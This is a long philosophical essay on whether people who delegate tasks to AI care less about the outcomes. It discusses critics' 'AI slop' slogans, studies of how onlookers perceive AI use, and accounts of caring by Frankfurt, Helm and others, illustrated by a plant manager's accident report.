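# Delegating a task to AI and caring about its outcome

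## The claim that delegating means not caring

Delegating a task means handing all or part of it to another person or a machine while keeping the right to accept, change or reject the result. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people have delegated a growing share of their work to AI systems, starting with short pieces of writing and moving on to computer programs. By 2026 some handed whole projects to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps towards a goal with little human help. Critics often take such delegation as a sign that the person has stopped caring about the work. But someone may, for example, lose all interest in writing a report and still care a great deal about what happens once people have read it.

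Critics usually make this claim as a slogan about writing. One version, which appears in both *The AI Con*, by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, and Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *I Hate Wasting Time on Identifying AI Slop*, is that if people "couldn't be bothered to write this", nobody else should be bothered to read it. O'Sullivan, in *I am so f**king sick of AI slop*, makes the same point about a person who "didn't care enough to actually compose a piece of writing themselves". Dan Sinker (2025) made the broadest version of the claim after the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* printed a supplement from an outside producer, full of facts, experts and book titles that an AI chatbot had made up. He concluded that nobody involved had cared, including the writer, the editors, the business and production staff, and even the readers, since two days passed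 before anyone noticed. He called the period the "Who Cares Era". His evidence was a series of failures to check, and it is disputed whether those failures show that people didn't care.

The opposing view is that only results matter and the choice of tool reveals nothing. Nick LeRoy, a search-engine marketing consultant, argues for this view in *Why AI deliverables should be judged by outcomes, not effort*, published in Search Engine Land. He imagines two pieces of work that solve a client's problem equally well, one made in 20 hours and the other in 20 minutes. If the work is accurate and useful, beats the alternative, and someone would put their name to it, he sees little reason to ask how it was made. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, goes further, writing that for a programmer who controls the ideas in the software, "looking at the code itself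 is suboptimal and often pointless".

Andy Budd (2026), in *If you can’t be bothered to write it*, answers the slogan by pointing to political speeches. Barack Obama supplied the argument, structure and tone, a speechwriter turned them into a draft, and Obama reworked it until it sounded like him. Few people would say he didn't care about the speech. But the comparison only defends someone who goes back and forth with a chatbot a few dozen times, as Budd says he sometimes does. It doesn't defend someone who publishes the first response unread, which Budd dislikes as much as Sinker does. Sinker concedes that he knows people, mostly programmers, who use AI and do care. Rachel Andrew (2026), who writes about web technology, takes a position close to both. She argues that machines don't care, so experts "who care deeply about the end result" have to control them.

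*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six preregistered studies with 3,935 British participants. Participants took a person's use of AI for a task as a sign that the person cared less about it. AI use hurt their view of the person's character most when the task was social, such as writing wedding vows or personal messages. A University of Kent news item on the study adds that using AI to write code or organise schedules drew far less criticism.

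Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, examined what people infer about someone who uses AI to write a message. Participants read a text message from a fictional friend, John, with or without a label saying he had used AI help, and rated his warmth from 1 to 7. The label lowered the rating for an apology from 5.83 to 4.75 and for a thank-you from 5.59 to 4.76. It did not lower the ratings for boasting and blaming messages, as it should have if people took it as a sign of coldness. The label seems to have made the message weaker evidence about John, whether the message made him look warm or cold. Participants also suggested why John had used AI. Of the 145 reasons the researchers counted, 73 were trouble finding the words and only 9 were disregard for the other person. Another 11 were laziness, which the researchers classed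 under competence; counting those as not caring would raise the total to only 20.

All of this concerns what onlookers think of people who delegate. It leaves open whether the people who delegate care any less.

### Process, output, outcome and purpose

Part of the disagreement comes from using "the result" to mean several different things. For example, a manager might have an AI system write a plant's monthly accident report. The *process* is the steps taken to do the task, here going through the incident log, grouping the entries and choosing the words. The *output* is what the task produces, here the report. The *outcome* is what the output brings about in the world, here that readers know what has been happening on the factory floor. The *purpose* is the outcome that gives people a reason to do the task, here fewer accidents. For some tasks, the purpose also includes having a particular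 person do them, but this is mostly not true of an accident report.

The manager can lose interest in drafting the report and still care about the accidents it covers. Suppose she leaves all the drafting to the AI. She reads its report, notices that three of the month's hand injuries happened at the same press, orders a guard for it, and checks next month's figures to see whether the injuries have stopped.

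Now suppose the report is just as accurate and clear, but the manager forwards it unopened to a head office where nobody opens it either. No one learns anything, the press gets no guard, and the report fails its purpose. She may still care about that purpose if she wrongly believes that somebody at head office acts on these reports. The word *disengagement* is best kept for ceasing to care about a task's purpose, as distinct from ceasing to attend to its process. Typing every word herself would not prevent disengagement, since a manager can write a careful report by hand each month and be indifferent to the injuries in it.

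Distinguishing outputs from purposes removes some of the disagreement. *Generative AI Pushes Outcome Over Process* (psychsciencenotes, 2024) objects that AI rests on the "flawed premise" that the outcome of creating something matters and the process does not. But its examples, a picture and a student's essay, are outputs. The purpose of a course essay is for the student to learn something, and a student who hands in a chatbot's essay has produced the output without achieving that purpose. When LeRoy says people should look only at outcomes, he means a client's solved problem, which is much nearer to a purpose. He could accept the complaint about essays without changing his position.

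### Degrees of delegation

People also differ in how much of the process they give up. The manager gives up the least when she writes the report herself and asks the AI for advice on which incidents might share a cause. Under *supervisory control*, a person watches the machine perform the task and intervenes, so the AI drafts the report section by section and the manager corrects it as it goes. In a full handover, she gives the AI the incident log and sees only the finished report.

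Sanfilippo makes a similar distinction in programming. In what he calls "automatic programming", a person guides the machine with a design and "continuous steering". In "vibe coding", a person describes the software in general terms and accepts the result "without being part of the process at all". Budd supervised the chatbot through dozens of rounds, whereas the newspaper supplement was handed over and nobody checked it properly even at the end.

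A person can delegate one part of a job and supervise another. Sanfilippo argues against reading code line by line, but he questions the AI about its design, tests the result, and decides what the software should become. He reads less code partly for the sake of the product, since he says reading it takes time away from testing and new ideas. He makes an exception for Redis, where he still checks all the AI-generated code. He believes this is mostly pointless, but he does it "out of respect for users", many of whom will open the files and change them by hand.

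The tasks people delegate to AI have grown. In January 2026 antirez reported finishing four jobs in hours instead of weeks by prompting an AI. In one of them, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, took about 20 minutes to reproduce his recent work on the internals of Redis from a design document. By the middle of the year he was asking how anyone could review 5,000 lines of new code a day. Once an AI works faster than a person can read, following each step uses up the time delegating was meant to save. So people move from taking advice towards handing over the whole task and seeing only the result.

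### Selection, causation and constitution

If people do care less, on average, about the tasks they delegate, that could be for three different reasons, and saying that delegating means not caring conflates them.

On the *selection* reading, people delegate tasks they already cared little about. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct evidence. In the study, 202 workers in the United States rated tasks from their own occupations, 171 tasks in all, on five statements adapted from the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", including "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change." When a task's pointlessness score was one standard deviation higher, workers' wish to have an AI do it completely was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. Workers also thought that more pointless tasks would need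 less of their own involvement.

These are wishes, and nobody observed what the workers actually delegated. The same person also gave all the ratings for a task, so someone fed up with it may have rated it low on everything. And a task can feel pointless to the person doing it while its purpose matters to them. One nurse in the sample rated ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful and recording patients' vital signs as less meaningful. Ghia and colleagues warn that tasks like recording vital signs may serve compliance or accountability. The accident report is also that kind of task, and a manager could find it a monthly nuisance and still worry deeply about the injuries.

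Selection may also affect who delegates. In *Grief and the AI Split*, Les Orchard (2026) thinks that programmers always fell into two camps, those who love the craft and those who want the computer to do something, and that nobody could tell them apart while everyone wrote code by hand. He puts himself in the second camp. Stephen Brennan (2026) speaks for the first in *Why I Don't Have Fun With Claude Code*, where he expects never to love such a tool "because I value the task it automates". If Orchard is right, the people who delegate most readily are the ones who cared about the result all along, which counts against the slogan. However, this evidence comes from a few bloggers describing themselves, and Sanfilippo, who says he loves writing software "line by line" but delegated it anyway, fits neither camp.

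To test selection, a researcher could ask people, before they have the tool, to rate how much they care about the outcome of each of their tasks and how much they like doing it, then record which tasks they delegate. If the delegated tasks scored low only on liking, that would support Orchard's version and count against the claim that delegating means not caring.

On the *causal* reading, people care at first, and delegating gradually makes them stop. Cal Newport, in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, quotes an engineer on carefully reviewing an agent's code. Under pressure to work faster, the engineer found it "easy to just blow it off" until systems started to break. He blames the tools for encouraging laziness, but he then went back to programming largely by hand because he wanted high-quality code that he understood. His attention had slipped, but he probably still cared about the outcome.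 People who care as much as ever can miss a machine's errors because they monitor it too loosely (automation complacency) or have lost the skill to spot them.

A survey that compares people who delegate with people who don't cannot show whether delegating makes people care less or people who care less delegate more, because either would produce the same gap. To distinguish the two, researchers need to measure caring first and then assign people at random. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) used this design to study a related question in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*. They recruited 1,491 volunteers to write fundraising messages for a non-profit that fights food insecurity, and randomly assigned either a human or an AI to evaluate the messages. Evaluation by AI cut effort by 11 to 14 percent among volunteers with little commitment to the cause and had no effect on the strongly committed.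 The volunteers still wrote the messages themselves, so the result doesn't apply directly to delegation. But it suggests that the effect of AI may depend on how much a person cared to begin with, in which case an average across everyone would be misleading.

For the accident report, the experiment would assign some plant managers to draft with AI and others to write by hand. If injuries later rose at one press and both groups knew it, slower action by the managers with AI drafts would be evidence of disengagement, but a loss of interest in the wording would not.

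On the *constitutive* reading, doing the task is part of caring about it, so handing it over already falls short, even if the caring never fades. In *Efficiency Isn't the Point* (2026), the schoolteacher Katie Leonard takes up Kurt Vonnegut's advice to write a poem, show it to no one and tear it up. "The process is the point," she writes, and for the poem that is plainly right, since a poem written by an AI and thrown away unread would be worth nothing to anybody. Her other main example gives weaker support. She argues that a teacher who lets an AI study her pupils' handwriting and style passes up chances to learn who these thirteen-year-olds are. That is a claim about consequences, and the teacher could in principle get to know them in some other way.

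In *2026 has been the most pivotal year in my career* (2026), a programmer reports no longer writing any code at work and being happier for it, but refuses to let an AI write their blog because "writing is thinking" and handing it over would "defeat the purpose". The two choices differ because the tasks have different purposes.

The way to test this reading is to hold the output and its effects fixed, change only who did the work, and ask whether the task still serves its whole purpose. Measuring how delegators feel would not test it. The accident report still serves its purpose, because the workers are just as safe. The answer is less clear for an apology. Participants in a study by Khadpe and colleagues read identical words and thought less of the sender when he had help, which looks like a loss. But the researchers attribute it to weaker evidence about him, and a friend who already knew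 he was sorry might not mind the help.

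## What it is to care about an outcome

Whether people who delegate a task care less about its outcome depends on what caring is. In *The importance of what we care about*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1982) distinguished caring from wanting. A desire may last only a moment. *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt* (Rousse, 2016) explains Frankfurt's idea that a person who cares about something looks ahead to how it will fare and arranges what he does around it. He also "makes himself vulnerable to losses and susceptible to benefits" as it does worse or better, in a line from Frankfurt's essay quoted in *On Being Attached* (Wonderly, 2016).

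Two decades later Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, illustrated the difference with someone idly flicking away a crumb. The person wants to do it, but wouldn't mind if the desire vanished. Someone who cares about something wants to keep wanting it, at least until he gets it. If he neglects it, he feels that he has slipped, and if the desire starts to fade, he tries to revive it. Suppose the plant manager reads about the three hand injuries and wishes they would stop. If the wish is gone by lunchtime and she doesn't mind, by Frankfurt's standard she never cared. If she remembers on Thursday that she hasn't called the engineer about the guard, and is annoyed with herself, she probably did care.

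Bennett Helm, another American philosopher, thinks this leaves out feeling. In *Freedom of the Heart*, he objects that someone could fully approve of his own wish to help the victims of a distant famine, have no contrary wish, and still not care about them. A spurned parent may also wish he didn't care about his child and go on caring. For Helm, caring about a goal consists in a pattern of emotions and desires centred on it: fear when something threatens it, hope when it may succeed, anger at whoever gets in the way, and a desire to pursue it. The pattern includes what the person would feel in other circumstances as well as what he feels now. In a talk for Biola University, Helm gave the example of a car owner who fears damage to his car and feels relief when there is none. That owner should also be upset when a branch falls on it. He can have this pattern of feeling even when he isn't thinking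 about the car.

Agnieszka Jaworska reaches a similar view in *Caring and Internality* (2007) by considering young children and people with Alzheimer's disease. She argues that they can care about things, so caring cannot depend on the ability to reflect on one's own motives, which is central to Frankfurt's account.

Frankfurt's and Helm's definitions of caring don't include attention, but both require some, since nobody can regret neglecting a thing or fear a threat to it without noticing the neglect or the threat. Jeffrey Seidman (2008) gives attention a larger role in *Caring and the Boundary-Driven Structure of Practical Deliberation*. Nobody can consider every possible course of action, and he argues that what people care about helps settle which ones they consider at all. In his example, he intends to repay money he borrowed from his brother, and he cares deeply about dealing honestly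 with him. When he learns that repaying it will mean giving up a holiday, he doesn't even reconsider. By contrast, he would drop his plan to take a particular highway to San Francisco at the first report of traffic, because he doesn't care which road he takes. A care can therefore direct a person's attention without being what he attends to. For example, someone may show that he cares about honesty by never thinking of keeping the money.

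Sevenhuijsen, in *Care and attention*, gives attention a more central place in caring. She asked her eight-year-old granddaughter what attention was, and the girl answered that it was what her grandmother gave her when they played or went out together. Sevenhuijsen thought this exactly right. It may well be right for a grandchild, because the attention is a large part of what she wants. But a safety guard on a press protects the workers equally well no matter who was thinking about them when it was installed.

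### The disengagement argument

Once caring involves attention, the critics' slogan about delegation can become an argument:

1. To care about an outcome is in part to be disposed to attend to what bears on it.
2. The process bears on the outcome.
3. Delegating withdraws attention from the process.
4. So delegating reduces caring about the outcome.

This is better than the slogan because it doesn't assume that anybody is lazy or cynical. If it is right, the manager cares less about the accidents as soon as she stops reading through the incident log, whatever she feels about them.

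If "disposed to attend" means attending continuously, the premise is false, because sleeping parents still care about their children. Wonderly describes Riley, who plans his morning run every day but seldom has time to talk to his sister June, who lives far away. He would be concerned if she were in difficulty, and Wonderly says he cares about her more than about running.

The more plausible meaning is that someone who cares is ready to turn her attention to the thing when something happens to it. The philosopher Jonathan Mitchell observes that much of what catches people's attention in daily life does so because of its emotional significance. A person who cares about something doesn't have to attend to it constantly, because events will draw her attention back. Some philosophers define caring as nothing more than a disposition to attend to something and respond to the reasons it provides,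 and even this definition requires only the disposition, not constant attention. But if the premise is about readiness, the argument fails. Delegating ends the manager's actual attention to the log, but it doesn't follow that she is no longer ready to open it if a figure looks wrong.

It is true that the process bears on the outcome, but some parts of a process matter far more than others. If the AI leaves out one of the hand injuries, the pattern at the press may disappear from the report, whereas writing "sustained" where she would have written "suffered" changes nothing on the factory floor. Wonderly reports Helm's example of someone who cares about a pitcher only as a tool for holding and pouring water. He needn't mind damage that leaves it able to do both. Likewise, a manager who cares about the log only as a means to safety should mind a missing injury but needn't mind the wording.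 The premise that the process bears on the outcome applies fully when the purpose of a task includes who does it, as with Vonnegut's poem.

How much attention a person withdraws by delegating depends on how much of the task she hands over. Even if the manager hands over the whole report, she may spend the attention she saves on something else that bears on the accidents. Suppose the report used to take her four hours a month and reading the AI's draft takes one. If she spends the other three hours watching how people use the press, rather than on next year's budget, she gives the accidents as much time as before, and probably to more effect. Experiments are needed to find out which people tend to do, and for now the argument rests on an assumed answer.

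A critic can repair it, though. Readiness is easy to have if it means only that the manager would be upset if somebody told her. Almost anyone would be upset to hear that a stranger had lost a finger, and Helm's famine example shows how little it takes to have a wish one approves of. So caring should usually include some effort to find out how the thing is going. When the manager wrote the report herself, she could hardly avoid noticing the press. After a full handover, she will notice it only if the AI's report happens to make it visible. If she knows this and makes no other arrangement, she has given up part of caring itself, beyond any change in where she looks.

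This version is much harder to answer, but it applies only to people who delegate without leaving themselves a way to hear bad news. The manager could tell the AI to list every machine that appears twice in a month, or ask the floor supervisor to ring her after any injury.

### Four hard cases

A parent asleep beside a baby monitor isn't watching the cot, but he can still hear if the baby cries. Few people would say he'd care more if he sat up all night, and by the third night he would be worse at looking after the baby. Now suppose he knows the monitor's battery is dead and goes to bed anyway, in a room too far away to hear crying. He is as ready as before to get up if he hears a cry, but he has stopped making sure he'll hear one, and that counts against him.

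A patient under general anaesthetic is a harder case for the readiness view, because no alarm would wake her. For two hours she can't respond to anything, yet she cares about the result as much as anyone could. This is possible because, as Frankfurt points out, caring extends over time. She chose the surgeon, asked about the risks and stopped eating the night before, and when she wakes she'll ask how it went. Her case also shows that a process can greatly affect an outcome even though her own attention to it would contribute nothing. She couldn't tell a good suture from a bad one, and even if she could, she couldn't do anything about it.

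People who delegate to AI sometimes compare themselves to this patient, but the comparison only partly holds. She relies on a surgeon's training and licence and on a hospital that reviews its failures. If she had picked the surgeon at random from a list, her friends would wonder how seriously she took the operation. Someone who gives an AI system work he can't judge needs a similar reason to trust it.

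Three investors might never open their statements for different reasons. Adam has his retirement savings in an index fund and knows that he sells in a panic when prices fall, so he sees an adviser once a year instead. Beth is so frightened of losses that she can't bear to look. Carl inherited the money and has never given it a thought. Of the three, only Carl doesn't care how his investment does. One could tell them apart by how they reacted to news that the fund had collapsed.

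Beth is a difficult case for the repaired argument because she avoids finding out how her money is doing. But her dread fits Helm's pattern very well, and it would be odd to say that she doesn't care about her savings when she lies awake over them, even though she looks after them badly. So caring about something normally includes trying to find out how it is doing, but a person can occasionally care without trying.

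The manager who never asks whether the work was done is the hardest to defend. Suppose that in January she told an AI agent to arrange the guard for the press, and by June she still hasn't asked whether anybody fitted it. If the agent was instructed to email her about any order that fell through, she had some reason to take silence as good news. Or she may have forgotten during a bad spring. Frankfurt's test is then whether she is horrified at herself or shrugs when someone mentions the press in June. She has disengaged if she shrugs even though the monthly figures on her desk have kept showing hand injuries.

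So the critics can be right about a particular person. But the evidence against her is her five months of silence and her shrug, which would count against her just as much if she had given the job to a human engineer.

These cases suggest a working definition. To care about an outcome is to keep wanting it until it comes about, to be disposed to feel and act according to how it is going, and normally to make some effort to learn how it is going. A person can do all of this while someone or something else carries out the process.

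### Attention, competence and responsibility

Riley shows that a person can care with very little attention. Wonderly also describes the reverse. Olivia works in a grocer's shop and is obsessed with her colleague Tim. She watches him at work, comes in on her days off to be near him and keeps a photograph she took of him in secret. When she learns that he is applying to a college in another state, she sabotages his application. Wonderly denies that Olivia cares about Tim in the ordinary sense, because she attends to him for the sake of her own security and is content to see him do badly. Similarly, someone can follow every step an AI takes because the process fascinates him, without caring how the product affects its users.

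Caring about an outcome is also different from being competent to achieve it. Suppose the manager reads the AI's report carefully but misses the pattern because the log lists the same press under two names. We can't tell from this mistake whether she minds people getting hurt. The newspaper staff who let the invented book titles through may have been indifferent, but they may also have been overstretched or unable to tell that the books didn't exist. But caring gives a person a reason to learn what she needs to know or to find someone who knows it, so if she could easily do either but goes for years without doing so, her ignorance begins to look like indifference.

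Responsibility means being answerable for what happens, and people can have it without caring. The manager answers for safety at the plant whether or not the injuries trouble her. Because she keeps the right to reject the AI's report, she is normally answerable for accepting it too. Helm points out that people can force themselves to do something because they are told to, without caring about it. A retired press operator, by contrast, may worry about his old colleagues every day without being answerable for what happens to them. A critic who shows that the manager neglected a duty has shown that she deserves blame, but not that she doesn't care.

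### Markers of care

Nobody can observe a disposition directly, so we have to infer from signs whether delegators still care. The accounts above give reason to look for four signs.

One sign of caring is checking more when the stakes are higher. On Seidman's view, the more deeply a person cares about something, the stronger she considers the reasons connected with it. The manager should therefore check the injury figures more closely than the canteen menu. How much her checking varies with the stakes is more useful to know than how much she checks overall. Someone who usually checks little but triples her checking for a dangerous machine gives better evidence of caring than someone who checks everything at the same rate. But checking takes time, and a person who cares may reasonably do little of it if the AI is seldom wrong or if she couldn't spot its mistakes. Blame for an accident also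 grows with its seriousness, so a manager who fears blame and one who cares may both check the injury figures more closely. An experiment that raises the stakes has to separate these motives, for instance by making sure that nobody will find out who missed the error.

Someone who cares about an outcome should be distressed if things go wrong and do something about it. The action is usually better evidence, since distress is easy to display. Both can be directed at something other than the outcome. A manager who is upset by a bad accident report may be thinking of her bonus, and we can tell by when she calms down. If she relaxes once head office is satisfied, even though the injuries continue, she was worried about head office and not the injuries. A lack of distress is weaker evidence of not caring than it looks, because some people are calm by temperament and nobody is distressed by a failure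 they haven't heard about. Helm's pattern also includes hope beforehand and relief when a danger passes, so a single outburst is weak evidence of caring without them.

To hope or fear for an outcome, a person also needs some idea of what it would mean for it to go well. After the handover, the manager should still know what the accident report is for and be able to reject one that reads smoothly but is useless. If she counts any report that arrives on time as a success, she has lost sight of its purpose. She doesn't have to be able to put the idea into words, though. Jaworska describes young children who care about things without reflecting on them, and Helm describes a traditional housewife who takes great pride in a well-run home without ever having considered whether she wanted to run one. But being able to state a goal doesn't show that someone cares about it, since a manager can recite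 the plant's safety target from memory and not care at all whether the plant meets it.

The last sign is willingness to give up money, time or something else the person wants for a better result. The manager might buy the guard with money she had planned to spend on something else, or run the press more slowly and accept the lost output. How much she gives up also depends on how much she has and whether she believes that giving up more would improve anything. Spending is weak evidence of caring if the money is someone else's, and people also spend money to stop thinking about a problem.

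Helm's main example shows how this sign in particular can mislead. Martin is a corporate executive who works long hours, provides well for his wife and two children, and is proud of it. He misses his son's school play and his daughter's soccer games and feels no great loss. He works hard for his family's welfare but doesn't care about the things they care about. When he recognises this, he resolves to change. Helm thinks he can do so only indirectly, by going to the games, making himself pay attention, and acting out the right hopes and disappointments until they become real. In the first few months, another parent at the games would see him turn up every week, cheer and complain about the referee, and would assume he already cared.

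## When doing the task yourself is part of its purpose

Martin, Helm's executive, could have paid someone to film his daughter's soccer games and tell him the scores. He would have learned as much about the games as he did by going, but his daughter presumably wanted him there, and nobody else could go in his place. Tasks like this give critics of delegation their strongest case, because someone who delegates them gives up part of their purpose, however good the result.

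In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. He expects readers to refuse to plug in for life, and concludes that people must want something besides experiences. To find out what, he imagines other machines, including one that would turn a person into whatever sort of person he'd like to be and a "result machine" that "produces in the world any result you would produce". Nozick gives the result machine only one sentence, but it helps to pick out tasks whose purpose includes doing them yourself. He says that what disturbs him most about all these machines is "their living of our lives for us".

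Suppose the result machine offers a novelist the exact book she would have finished in four years. If she trusts the machine and still declines, she wants something besides the book's existence, probably to write it herself. But her refusal doesn't show that a novelist who accepts is indifferent to his book. Now suppose the machine offers a chemist the drug she would have discovered in four years, for a disease that is killing people today. If she declined because she enjoys the search, we would doubt that she cared about the patients, because someone who cared about them would delegate.

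A refusal might also mean very little. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, ethics textbooks long treated the tank as a decisive argument, until experiments in the 2010s cast doubt on it. In one of these, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine, and many chose to stay. People may prefer whatever they are used to. Nobody ran these experiments on the result machine, but the same doubt applies. Someone who has always carried water from a well may be proud of it, but few people with taps want to go back to carrying water. Someone who refuses a machine for life might also accept it for an afternoon. When Nozick returned to the tank in 1989, he allowed that its pleasures might be acceptable "in limited doses". Likewise, the novelist could refuse to let the result machine live her life but still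 use it to do her taxes.

### Making, practising and playing

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes making from action. Making has an end beyond itself, such as the house a builder produces, whereas good action is its own end. A machine can build a house for someone, but it can't be brave for him. Most acts, however, are both making and action. J. L. Ackrill, a British scholar of Aristotle, gave the example of a man who repays a debt by mending his neighbour's fence, where the mending counts as making and the repayment as action. If the man sends a machine to mend the fence, he has probably still repaid his neighbour, so Aristotle's distinction doesn't tell us which tasks people have to do themselves.

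In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre describes goods that a person can get only by taking part in an activity. He imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old by giving him sweets for playing and more sweets for winning. As long as the child wants only sweets, he has every reason to cheat. MacIntyre hopes the child will come to want goods that only chess and games like it can give, such as a certain kind of strategic imagination. If he cheated then, he would defeat only himself. MacIntyre calls these goods *internal* to a practice, and he calls sweets, money and fame *external* because there are other ways to get them. If an AI chose the child's moves, he could still win the sweets, but he wouldn't gain the internal goods.

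But practices such as medicine and farming also serve people who don't take part in them. A surgeon who keeps operating by hand to exercise her skill, when a machine would lose fewer patients, puts her own internal goods ahead of their lives. MacIntyre's account also doesn't settle how much of a practice someone can hand over. He counts architecture as a practice but not bricklaying, so an architect can presumably leave the bricklaying to others. Sanfilippo could say the same about writing lines of code. Brennan, who values the task that the AI automates, would reply that writing those lines is the practice for him.

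C. Thi Nguyen's *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) describes *striving play*, in which a player adopts the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. For example, a climber tries hard to reach the top of a rock but ignores the footpath round the back. Scott Griffith, who teaches computing at Whitworth University, describes similar choices in *Love of Craft* (2024). He prints T-shirts in his basement, though he can buy better ones, and bakes what he calls sub-par pizza down the street from one of the best pizzerias in town. He does these things because he loves the process, so an AI that improved the pizza would be no use to him. He admits that living this way takes money and free time.

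Striving play explains hobbies much better than it explains work. Unlike the climber, who can forget about the summit once he is home, the manager has to keep caring about the injuries. If she turned down a quicker way to solve the puzzle of the accident log because she enjoyed working on it, she would be treating injuries to other people's hands as a game. Even in games, the struggle isn't always enough. Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, lost 1–4 to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo. He could have kept struggling against human opponents, but *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities?* quotes a 2024 interview in which he said that after losing to AI he "could no longer enjoy the game", and retired. He seems to have wanted the achievement of being among the best at something, as well as the struggle.

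John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that automation can open an "achievement gap" at work. As Scripter (2026) summarises their argument in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, valuable things still get done, but people no longer play a crucial part in doing them and so lose one of the things that make work meaningful. Knell and Rüther later added "striving gaps", arguing that AI can take away a worthwhile process as well as credit for the result.

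A common reply to such worries is that people can find meaning elsewhere. Danaher himself argued in 2017 that people achieve excellence, community and status through hobbies and voluntary work, and would do so more often if their jobs left them time. Scripter, writing about people who lose their jobs to AI, answers that what gives a life meaning depends on its history. On his view, if a woman who has translated novels for thirty years loses that work, taking up tennis doesn't replace what she lost, even if tennis is just as worthwhile.

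Someone who delegates a single task loses less of an achievement than that translator, and whether she loses any depends on which outcome we look at. The manager can't take much credit for a report that an AI drafted, but she can take credit for preventing injuries if she noticed the pattern at the press and had the guard fitted. Any lost achievement is the worker's own loss, and she may regret it while caring as much as ever about what the work is for.

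### What people owe to each other

Sometimes a particular person has to do a task because someone else has a claim on them. Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, makes this case for decisions such as a prison sentence or the refusal of a life-saving treatment. She grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI might always reach the same verdict as human experts. But she argues that a judge still has duties to the defendant, and a doctor to her patient, because of their roles. Those duties include what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called *recognition respect*, the respect people are entitled to simply as moral agents.

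Susienka argues that somebody has to "bear the moral weight" of a sentencing decision by endorsing it for this particular person, aware of what it will do to her life. An AI can't do that, in her view, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and doesn't share human vulnerability. So a judge who only reads out an AI's sentence fails the defendant, even if the sentence is correct. This would still be true if the court sentenced everybody by AI and so treated them all the same. Susienka thinks delegating also harms the judge, because having to apply a law to real people keeps him asking whether it is a good law. If enough people hand over such decisions, she argues, they may stop feeling responsible for their society.

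One compromise is for the AI to recommend a sentence and a judge to approve it. Susienka doubts this would work, because the judge would be under pressure to go along with the AI. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warned in a report for the Council of Europe that people in this position may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they only partly control. Susienka adds that approving a machine's decision leaves more distance between the judge and the defendant. But much of this is a prediction about how judges would behave. A judge who read the whole file, tested the AI's sentence against it and adopted the sentence as his own would seem to bear the weight of the decision. Judges can fail to bear that weight without AI too, as when a tired judge sentences someone by habit in four minutes.

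Susienka also avoids the hardest choice, between accuracy and recognition, by assuming equal verdicts. If the AI sent fewer innocent people to prison, an innocent defendant would have an excellent reason to prefer it, and she doesn't say how much accuracy is worth giving up for recognition. She also objects that an AI judges a person by statistics about other people, but doctors do something similar whenever they quote a survival rate.

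Even if Susienka is right, the judge may still care what happens to the defendant. Perhaps he let an AI decide her sentence because he had read about bias among judges and wanted her to get a fair one. If so, his concern for her would have led him to fail to give her something he owed her.

In grading, it sometimes matters who does the work. A student learns how many answers she got right from a multiple-choice score, whoever adds it up. Comments on an essay are informative too, but Griffith expects that if students learned that an AI had written his feedback and emails, they would ask what they were paying tuition for. He thinks they value mentoring because a person does it. He didn't ask them, though, and a student might prefer two pages from a machine to three lines from an exhausted teacher. The reader of a recommendation letter wants the judgment of someone who knows the candidate. A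 professor can provide that by dictating her judgments and having an AI put them in order, but not by giving the AI a CV and asking for praise, even if every sentence turns out to be true.

Colleagues also owe each other some effort, and AI has made it harder to tell who has put it in. Niederhoffer and colleagues defined "workslop" in 2025 as AI-generated work that passes for good work but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In *AI Workslop*, Karl de Fine Licht (2026) cites a representative survey of American full-time desk workers in which 37.6 percent said they had received low-effort, low-quality or unhelpful AI work in the past month. Dealing with it took them about 3.3 hours a month. In the same survey, 52.5 percent said they had sent such work themselves.

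People who receive workslop often conclude that the sender made little effort. De Fine Licht argues that this inference is unreliable. Shirking is defined by withheld effort, while workslop is defined by the quality of the output and the tool used to produce it. The same hollow report could therefore come from a colleague who did nothing or from one who worked hard on a subject she barely knew. Managers influence which of these happens, since they set deadlines and decide who gets which task. De Fine Licht accepts that the inference is sometimes reasonable, because workslop and withheld effort often occur together.

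De Fine Licht also suggests that delegating can hide the burden from the person who causes it. In die-rolling experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people were far more willing to let a machine cheat for them when they could give it a vague goal instead of telling it to lie. De Fine Licht treats this as a partial analogy, since most people who send workslop aren't trying to cheat anyone. But someone who types "draft the report" and forwards the result may never notice how much work they have made for others. On de Fine Licht's account, they still act wrongly if the burden is substantial and they could reasonably have prevented it, though they may not deserve blame. If they carry on after colleagues tell them about the lost hours, it becomes much harder to believe that they care.

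### Effort as a sign of care and effort as care

If a colleague's report is sound, few people mind whether it took her an hour or a minute. But a widow may value the hour a friend spent writing his letter of condolence. The hour is a sign that he cares, since people seldom spend that long on someone they are indifferent to. It may also be part of caring for her, because he spent it remembering her husband, and she wanted somebody to remember him.

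Suppose she already knows how he feels because he has sat with her every evening for a week. If she would still be sorry to hear that an AI had written the letter, she wanted the remembering itself, not only a sign of his feelings. Someone who is owed an apology likewise wants both evidence of regret and for the other person to have worked out what he did wrong. If an AI works it out for him, he hasn't done that. Using an AI does less damage if he knows exactly what he did but can't find a decent way to say it.

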